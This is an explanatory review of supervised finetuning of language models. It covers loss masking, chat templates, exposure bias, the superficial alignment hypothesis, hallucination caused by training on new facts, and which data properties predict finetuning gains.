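# What determines the outcomes of supervised finetuning of language models: data, templates and loss masking

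## How supervised finetuning works

Supervised finetuning (SFT), which many authors call instruction tuning, further trains a large language model that has already learned to predict text. A developer collects prompts together with the responses the model should give, then trains the model to make those responses more probable. The procedure fits in one short formula, but the formula doesn't specify what the examples contain, how software converts them into the tokens the model reads, or which of those tokens count in training. Two teams that apply it to the same starting model can therefore get very different results.

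### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which training should make "jumps" the most probable of 32,000 tokens, and then "over" the most probable once "jumps" is in place. The token loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce this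 loss.

Pretraining runs this procedure over an enormous collection of web pages, books and code to produce a base model. A base model continues text, and a question has many plausible continuations. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lists of quiz questions are common on the web. In Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike describes the same behaviour in GPT-3, the company's main model at the time. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old could produce a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old.

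A base model may well be able to produce the right answer. Lambert shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It started with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem to GPT-3 being trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what the user wants.

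### One example, from messages to weight update

SFT uses the same prediction task as pretraining but trains on different text. For example, one training pair might be the prompt "What is 2+2?" and the response "4". The dataset stores this pair as a list of two messages, one with the role "user" and one with the role "assistant". A model cannot take in a list of messages, so a rule called the chat template turns it into one string. The string contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and a marker that ends it. The tokenizer then converts the string into token numbers. Users of the finished model must apply the same template, because mismatches cause failures.

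Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used essentially this scheme in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper that introduced the Tülu models. They finetuned models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters on twelve instruction datasets and needed one format for all of them. The program that runs the model stops generating when their end marker appears, so the model has to learn to produce the marker like any other token.

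The next step is to set the labels, which are the correct answers at each position. Each label is the token that follows, so the list of labels is the token sequence shifted by one place. The label is "4" at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the end marker at "4". Finally, the loss mask gives each label a 1 if it counts toward the loss and a 0 if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues count only the tokens after the assistant marker and before the next user marker, a choice that became standard but isn't necessarily the best one. The table shows these steps for the pair, using invented probabilities and treating each word or symbol as one token for simplicity.

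| Token to predict | Mask | Probability | Token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| + | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| ? | 0 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| marker that opens the assistant's turn | 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| marker that ends the turn | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The marker that opens the user's turn has no row because nothing precedes it. Write x_t for the token at position t and m_t for its mask. The SFT loss is then

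$$L = \frac{\sum_t m_t \, \ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad \ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Here the average is (0.69 + 3.00) / 2, or about 1.84. Without the mask, the average over all nine predictions would be 2.18, and the prompt would account for four fifths of the total. The ratio of prompt length to response length varies widely between real datasets. Wang and colleagues report that the average prompt in Flan V2, a collection built from older language-processing datasets, is eleven times as long as the average response. In ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, the responses are five times as long as the prompts.

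Wang and colleagues write their loss as a plain sum, without the division in the formula above. That division is the default in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, whose *CrossEntropyLoss* averages over every label except those with a special "ignore" value, normally −100. For one example, the division only rescales the loss, but in a batch that mixes long and short responses, it also changes how much each response counts.

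Small details of the training code, often hidden from the user, determine which tokens count toward the loss. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, the finetuning guide for its Nemotron models, includes a separate step that shifts the loss mask by one position, because a mask built on the tokens would otherwise be one position off from the labels. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a popular open-source tool, the default mask depends on how the user has stored the data. If the data has separate "prompt" and "completion" fields, the tool trains only on the completion. If the same text is stored as a single list of messages, the tool also trains on the prompt, unless the user turns on the option to train only on assistant messages.

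In the final step, the training program updates the weights. It computes the gradient, the direction in which each weight would have to move to raise the loss, and shifts every weight a little the opposite way. At the model's output, a correct token with probability p receives an upward push of 1 − p, and every other token in the vocabulary receives a downward push equal to its own probability. So "4" gets a push of 0.5, while the end marker, which had a low probability, gets 0.95. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, likewise describes the model as moving towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to generate that token. If later updates bring the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss for this pair falls to 0.16.

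Masking a token removes its loss, so the model isn't trained to predict what users will type. The token still affects training because it stays in the input. The model uses the question to predict "4", and the update also changes the weights that process the question.

In the invented numbers, most of the loss comes from the end marker, and something similar happens in practice. Lambert suggests an exercise that finetunes a one-billion-parameter base model, OLMo 2, on a small dataset called No Robots. Before finetuning, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers concisely and stops.

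### Correct history in training, its own history in use

When the training program computes the loss on the end marker, the preceding token is the "4" from the dataset, even if the model would have written "5". This practice is called teacher forcing, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits it to Williams and Zipser (1989). Because all the correct tokens are available from the start, the computer can process every position in parallel without waiting for the model to generate anything. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that teacher forcing also makes training more stable.

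At inference, the model conditions on the tokens it has already produced instead of on a response from the dataset. If it makes a mistake in line two of a ten-line calculation, it has to write line three after a wrong line two. If every demonstration was correct, no training example looked like that. This mismatch between training and inference is usually called exposure bias. Thinking Machines compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice will rarely reach.

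Papers disagree widely about how much it harms a model to train on correct text but then generate from its own. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model that makes an error will keep reasoning from it until the argument collapses. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss of quality in models that generate audio, but cites experiments in which text models were barely affected. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures the effect directly in models that handle images as well as text. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, it adds up, token by token, how far a small model's predictions diverge from those of the larger model it learned from. The total is higher when the small model continues its own text than when it continues the correct text, and the gap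 widens with length. The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the totals are cumulative and a small constant disadvantage at each token would also produce one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned integers to common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running sum. Nearly all the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. If each step succeeded independently 99% of the time, a model would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, that chance fell below 50% within 15 steps.

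To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped as that share rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, got worse when it contained them. The exception was a group of Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

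Errors therefore lead to further errors, at least in the ordinary chat models of 2025. It is less clear how much teacher forcing in SFT contributes to this, because the experiment concerns whole turns while exposure bias concerns single tokens, and the models had also been through other kinds of training. Sinha and colleagues also offer a slightly different explanation, that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. If so, a few demonstrations of recovery might not be enough. An older remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces the correct history with the model's own output during training.

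### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends only on the demonstration and the model's probabilities. If the dataset answers "What is 2+2?" with "5", training makes "5" more probable. If nine copies of the question have the answer "4" and one has "5", the loss is lowest when the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1, so a model that always answered correctly would have a higher loss.

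The loss also doesn't reflect how much an error matters. Suppose a demonstration says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the model splits its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney". The token loss is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if a demonstration calls a film "good" and the model splits its probability evenly between "good" and "fine". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one reason for wanting a different objective, since training on likelihood treats an invented fact like a choice between synonyms. Another is that it trains the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

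Their results fit the complaint. They finetuned models on Reddit posts and the summaries that the posters had written. Human raters gave the top score to 23% of those original summaries and 20% of the summaries from the finetuned 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the model roughly matched its demonstrations. A version trained further on human preferences got the top score 45% of the time. Its summaries were also longer, which explained about a third of the gap between the two models when raters compared each model's summaries with the originals.

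Imitation can also weaken a skill. Wang and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on grade-school mathematics, where it scored 14.5% before finetuning. SFT on worked solutions raised the score to 40%, while SFT on SuperNI, a collection of conventional language-processing tasks, instead lowered it to 4%. The most likely reason for the drop is that the model learned to imitate SuperNI's answers, which are mostly short and show no working.

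### SFT among the other stages

Pretraining comes first and gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. SFT then applies the same loss to a much smaller set of chosen examples, which teaches the model to follow the format of a conversation and to answer. Preference optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, compares whole responses, so it can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model write attempts and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct.

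Thinking Machines compares SFT and reinforcement learning by the feedback they give. SFT gives feedback on every token, but on text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the model's own text, including its mistakes, but a long attempt may receive only one reward at the end. Developers combine the two methods because they are complementary. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 successor to GPT-3, began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT twice. The first round used more than 100,000 reasoning samples to prepare it for reinforcement learning. The second used about 800,000 samples, most of them filtered output from the model that the reinforcement learning had produced.

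Most experiments on SFT test the model as soon as finetuning ends. Lambert tells practitioners that a model can recover from some noise in its SFT data if more training follows, so a flaw seen in these experiments may be gone from the model that users get.

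## What finetuning adds to a pretrained model and what it only brings out

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, while SFT can turn a rambling base model into a usable assistant with a few thousand examples. So little text is unlikely to teach the model much about the world. A natural explanation is that the base model could already do most of what the finetuned model does, and SFT only gets it to do so on request. This explanation holds up well for the form of an answer but less well for facts, where SFT can even make a model lose knowledge from pretraining.

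### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training it to act as an assistant) teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They collected 1,000 examples: 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 that they wrote themselves and 50 from SuperNI. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared one style. They finetuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples with the ordinary SFT loss.

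Crowd workers compared the result, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no clear difference in 65% of cases against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model finetuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike any in its training set. It gave excellent answers to nine and failed on four, so it wasn't just copying formats from its training data.

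These results show that 1,000 examples can produce a decent assistant, but a larger set might teach more, and GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes such studies for showing that superficial methods work to a certain degree without measuring how much of alignment is superficial.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the model's weights:

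$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the weights and P the program. The hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. A program may contain a prompt, a small set of added weights, or training examples on which it finetunes the model. The team compresses the examples with the model itself, so each adds roughly the sum of its token losses, in bits, to the program's length. Text that the model already predicts well adds very little.

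A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the open model Olmo3 32B from below 30% to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The ability clearly came from pretraining, because the best score with the smaller Olmo3 7B was 67.6%, compared with 1.1% for the same network before any training.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the best scores required more than a megabyte. The developers' full post-training of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, raised the best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, though the training data included material for that benchmark. Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert had objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more post-training data. The new definition allows for this by making the hypothesis a matter of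 degree, since a few hundred bytes may be enough to reach one target score but far too little to reach a higher one.

### Training on responses alone

If SFT mainly sets the form of the answer, it should work without the instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, using a method they called response tuning. Each training sequence consists of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by a response. This goes further than loss masking, which leaves the prompt in the input. The model never sees an instruction during finetuning, so it can't learn which response belongs to which instruction. At test time it receives an instruction in the usual template.

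The researchers finetuned four base models on only the responses from three datasets, and finetuned the same models on the full instruction-response pairs for comparison. Three students then rated the models' answers to 805 test instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers the students found unacceptable, first for models finetuned on full pairs and then for those finetuned on responses alone.

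| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 13 | 7 / 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 16 | 5 / 8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 96 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 11 | 3 / 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 99 | 8 / 13 | 7 / 18 | 14 / 17 |

Most of the improvement over the base model therefore doesn't depend on pairing instructions with responses. Training on responses alone may still give the model information about the instructions, because the question can often be inferred from the response. For example, an answer that opens by offering to plan three days in Paris leaves little doubt about the request. To reduce this effect, An and colleagues also trained Llama on 1,000 news passages, which weren't written in response to questions. GPT-4 gave the resulting model an overall score of 3.24 for response quality, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 4.00 for response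 tuning on Alpaca. This test only partly addresses the concern, because GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages in the tone of a friendly assistant.

Refusals are a harder test because the model has to work out which requests to refuse. The team mixed up to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. Gemma 2 9B with Alpaca responses then refused 88% of harmful requests, close to the 92% it refused when trained on full pairs. Other combinations did much worse. Mistral with Alpaca responses refused 49%, against 89% with pairs, and Gemma 2 2B with LIMA responses refused 25%, hardly more than the 24% it refused with no added refusals. So some base models can match refusals to harmful requests without being trained on the pairs, but the results vary too much across models and datasets for developers to rely on this.

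Training on instruction-response pairs also helps a model follow the details of an instruction. On a benchmark that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama met 77% of them after training on Alpaca pairs and 69% after training on the responses alone. The untuned model met 36%. In one example, the instruction required keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the question and separated them with commas.

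None of this is evidence that SFT adds knowledge. Across six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, untuned Llama averaged 59.9%, compared with 56.2% after training on Alpaca's instruction-response pairs and 54.1% after training on its responses alone.

### Facts that the base model lacks

Finetuning works differently when a demonstration contains a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions generated from the Wikidata database. To find out what the base model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. For example, the model answered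 "Where is Benedict located?" with Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, but the correct answer was Hubbard County. Unknown facts made up 36% of the collection.

The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, deleting the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the unknown examples did real harm. A linear formula fitted the results closely (R² = 0.86):

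$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. Going from a fully learned set of known facts to a fully learned set of unknown ones costs about 16 percentage points.

The model also got worse at recalling facts it had reliably recalled before finetuning. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes over the training set.

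Gekhman and colleagues interpret their results as partly supporting the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model learned new facts slowly, which suggests that most factual knowledge does come from pretraining. But SFT changed more than style. Training on facts the base model got right only some of the time gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Most of the gain came on test questions that the base model also got right only some of the time, so training on such facts apparently makes others like them easier to recall.

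The experiment used one model, and later work has found the effect in others. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, kept the rest unknown, and then finetuned the model on questions. When all the training examples for one attribute, such as the university, were about unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it knew.

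They also revised the earlier picture by finding that a small number of unknown examples did severe damage if they were the only examples of their kind, but much less if known examples of the same kind stayed in the training set. The overall share of new facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk. In a mostly familiar dataset, a small batch of questions about, say, a company's unreleased products could do more harm than its size suggests.

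### More data and undone updates

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of data changes the result. They sorted factual questions into five groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, then finetuned five Llama models on different numbers of examples from each group, making one pass through the data. The Llama 3 models did best with 240 examples and up to 14 percentage points worse with 1,920.

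The team then undid part of the training by resetting the weights with the largest relative change (the size of the change divided by the original value) to their values in the base model. The table shows test accuracy for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| How often the base model was right | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920, with 20% of weights reset | 1,920, with 60% reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
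| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 0.5 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 | 0.6 |

In these runs, extra data did serious harm only when the base model seldom or never knew the facts. It helped slightly for the best-known facts. The peak at 240 examples isn't a general rule, since the Llama 2 models peaked at other training set sizes. With 1,920 examples, the best training facts were again those the model half knew, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues.

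The two studies differ on when the harm begins. Gekhman and colleagues saw it appear as the model learned the unknown facts. In the top row of the table, the model could answer only 17% of its 1,920 training questions but had already lost ten points on the test. A developer would do better to watch accuracy on held-out questions than to count the new facts the model has learned.

Resetting a fifth of the weights recovered almost all of that loss, while accuracy on the training questions fell by only about one point. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates in SFT are unnecessary for improving knowledge. That figure refers to relative change, and a weight that starts near zero can show a very large relative change after a tiny step. The 20% of weights that changed most account for about 92% of the total on this measure, but this doesn't mean they hold 92% of what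 the model learned. Some of the updates are essential, because resetting 60% of the weights destroys the model's ability to answer.

### Learning to assert without knowing

Before anyone had run these experiments, several researchers, including John Schulman, then at OpenAI, had suggested why new facts might cause hallucination. Suppose that in a demonstration, the question is where Benedict is and the answer is Hubbard County, a fact the base model has not learned. SFT still lowers the loss by making that answer more probable. On this view, after many such examples, the model may learn to give a plausible name whenever it gets a question of this form, even when it has not learned the answer.

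Two of Gekhman and colleagues' results fit this account. The damage spread to kinds of question not in the training set, so learning where places are located could spoil answers about who founded a company. And when the team replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, which stayed at 61.8%. However, the model declined to answer more than 40% of the test questions, and at the best stopping point it answered about 36% of all test questions correctly, compared with 43% for the version that always answered.

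A habit of guessing explains why a model invents an answer when it has none, but it doesn't explain the loss of well-known facts, where the model gives a wrong answer to a question it used to get right every time.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares this explanation with two others, limited capacity and interference between stored facts, and finds that interference is a main cause. When a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When it learned the same kind of fact about places with names like "Loc_fcfb42", it made no such mistakes, even after learning many of these facts. Both sets of examples train the model to assert something it didn't know, so a habit of assertion should have caused mistakes in both cases. But Bergadena resembles a real city name, and its representation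 overlaps with those of real cities, so changing one disturbs the others. The "I don't know" result is also compatible with interference, because a model that learns to decline doesn't have to store a new fact.

Dang and colleagues found another part of the mechanism. After training on unknown people, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. Accuracy fell by about 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. This is compatible with the Bergadena result, where similarity of meaning mattered, because one experiment varied the names and the other varied the text around them. Dang and colleagues also found that putting known facts at the end of training, as a fifth of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts.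 Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data helped less.

The habit of guessing probably still matters for questions the model could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a finetuned model gives unfamiliar questions the kind of response it saw for unfamiliar examples in training, so it answers confidently if those examples contained confident answers.

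### Which behaviour the evidence covers

The evidence for the superficial view comes mostly from open-ended requests to an assistant, with responses judged by people or GPT-4. This evidence covers form, tone, relevance to the request and, less reliably, refusal. The task-complexity measurements extend it to school mathematics, translation and instructions that can be checked for compliance, but at scores below the best from full post-training.

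The evidence that new facts cause harm comes mainly from short-answer questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists studies that found the same effect in long-form answers and for individual claims in instruction data. In one, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared training a model on its own text with training it on text from a version that could look things up. The model trained on the looked-up text was less factual, probably because that text contained facts it didn't have. None of these experiments tests whether SFT can teach a model a new way to reason, which takes different training data and usually much longer responses.

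## Which properties of the training data predict the result

The LIMA study showed that 1,000 well-chosen examples can produce a decent assistant, but we can't tell from a single dataset which of its properties mattered. To find out, we need to train many models on many datasets in the same way. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using 1,070 finetuning jobs.

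### Ten datasets under one procedure

The study used 12 base models of seven to nine billion parameters, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese, and ten English datasets. Three datasets contained general requests (Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat, a set of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT), two contained code, two contained mathematics, and three contained older language-processing tasks from FLAN. Most runs took 1,000 random examples from one dataset, put them in a plain question-and-answer template and trained the model on them for ten passes. The resulting models were tested on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, school and professional exams, and instruction following. Eleven jobs ran out of memory, and the main results exclude two models because of evaluation problems.

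Finetuning on Alpaca or UltraChat raised scores on most benchmarks. FLAN lowered most scores, except on Natural Questions, a factual question-answering benchmark that is also one of FLAN's sources. The mathematics datasets mainly improved mathematics, while Magicoder, one of the code datasets, improved programming and a wider range of other tasks. LIMA brought no large gain compared with Alpaca and UltraChat. This is evidence against the idea that careful curation matters more than anything else, but human raters compared whole responses in LIMA's original evaluation, whereas most of these benchmarks only check whether an answer is right.

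FLAN probably did badly for the same reason that SuperNI made a LLaMA model much worse at arithmetic. The examples in its knowledge subset average 22 words, compared with 397 in UltraChat, so the model learns to answer without showing its working.

The datasets had broadly similar effects across base models, especially within a family such as Llama or Mistral, but some models gained from almost every dataset and others from hardly any. Two datasets could also complement each other in one model and conflict in another. A ranking of datasets on one base model is therefore only a rough guide to their ranking on another. The language of pretraining mattered surprisingly little, and models that improved on an English exam after English-only finetuning tended to improve on the Chinese and Japanese versions too.

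### Perplexity, length and similarity

Harada and colleagues found that, of the data properties they examined, the perplexity of the training text under the base model best predicted the average change in score. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss, so an average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. For many models and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains.

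Length had only a modest correlation with improvement, and topical similarity to the test had an even weaker one. Similarity, measured with BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.112 with the gain in score, too weak to distinguish from chance. BERTScore compares texts by the representations that BERT, a small language model, gives their words. Mathematics data did help with mathematics and code with programming, but datasets that resembled the test weren't better choices on average.

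One plausible explanation is that training on predictable text changes the model less and so does less damage to its existing knowledge, which would fit the harm that unfamiliar facts do. But the result is a correlation, and the more than a thousand runs used only ten datasets, most of them represented by 1,000 examples. The datasets also differ in much besides perplexity. OpenAI's models wrote the responses in Alpaca and UltraChat, people on web forums wrote most of LIMA, and FLAN consists of old test sets converted into questions with terse answers. Text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another, so low perplexity may just be a sign of fluent, complete answers in the style of an assistant. Two of the benchmarks use GPT-4o as the judge, which may also favor that style.

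### Changing only the response

A better test keeps the instructions the same and changes only the responses. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected 350,400 instructions from the open datasets behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, each with at least two responses. For every instruction they picked the response to which the base model gave the highest probability, the one to which it gave the lowest, or one at random. The table shows the average score on benchmarks of chat, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming. (The published table labels the lowest-probability run "Highest", apparently by mistake.)

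| Base model | Least probable response | Random response | Most probable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

Differences in topic or in the number of examples can't explain these results. All three models did worse when trained on all the available responses than when trained on only the most probable ones, although the full set had about three times as many examples.

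Style could still play a part, because different models wrote the competing responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled ten responses to each instruction from a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, and trained Mistral 7B on the most probable of the ten. The trained model won 33.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, against 24.3% for one trained on an existing dataset that Qwen2.5-72B also wrote. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 28.1% and 25.8%. So fit to the base model seems to help even when the same model writes all the responses, but most of the gain in this test came with longer answers.

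The principle also has a limit. When the team trained base models on solutions from an already finetuned copy of the same model, which should fit very well, the results were much worse than with the original dataset. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found a similar limit for long chains of thought. They had eleven reasoning models, the teachers, solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then finetuned five base models, the students, on each teacher's solutions. The table gives results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B, with six of the teachers. The scores are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks, and the token loss is the student's loss on the solutions before training.

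| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average token loss | Student's score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 71.0 | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron Super | 82.3 | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 92.3 | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The student did worst when trained on the most surprising solutions, but the least surprising ones didn't give the best result. Yang and colleagues argue that very familiar text leaves the student little to learn. The evidence for that is thin for this student, because Magistral, which wrote the least surprising solutions, was also the weakest teacher in the table and may have made more mistakes. The table also shows that a teacher's strength is a poor guide to how well its student will do. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, produced a worse student here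 than a model with eight billion.

As a better guide they propose dividing the ranks of the tokens by their losses:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t r_t}{\sum_t \ell_t},$$

where r_t is 1 if the correct token was the student's first choice, 2 if it was the second, and so on. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.1, and so a loss of 2.3. If it was the student's second choice, the ratio for that token is 0.87. If it was the eighth, the ratio is 3.5. A low ratio thus picks out text that the student wouldn't have written but finds reasonable. Ordering the teachers by this ratio nearly reproduced their order by student performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 across the five students. So far this result covers only mathematics.

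### Selected data against random data

Researchers have proposed many methods for selecting the best finetuning examples from a large collection, but a surprising number of them do worse than random sampling in controlled tests. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared nine approaches by choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and finetuning Llama 2 7B on them. A random sample balanced across the pool's sources averaged 42.2 on seven benchmarks. Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity gave 34.2, and choosing from the middle of the perplexity range gave 39.4. This agrees with Harada and colleagues that high perplexity predicts worse results, but the study didn't test the lowest-perplexity examples.

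The best method, RDS+, scored 46.4. It requires a few dozen or a few hundred sample questions and answers of the kind the developer cares about. The method represents each example by a weighted average of the base model's internal activations, then selects the closest remaining example from the pool for each sample in turn. With a pool of 5.8 million examples, its score rose to 50.5, while balanced random sampling stayed at about 41.

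RDS+ selects examples by their similarity to the target task, which was nearly useless as a predictor in Harada's experiments. The two findings are compatible because Harada's team compared whole datasets using the representations of a different and much smaller model, whereas RDS+ compares single examples using the base model's own representations. RDS+ can assemble a set of worked solutions from many sources that mostly cover other topics.

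Only RDS+ and one method based on text embeddings beat balanced random sampling when selecting 326,000 examples to serve all seven benchmarks at once. RDS+ also beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture, by 50.9 to 49.5. With Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Tülu 3 pool, its lead over random sampling shrank to 1.4 points (76.1 against 74.7), and the official Tülu 3 mixture scored 73.3. Scoring millions of examples also takes compute that could instead be used to train on more random data. With that compute counted, RDS+ outperformed random sampling only for selections of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

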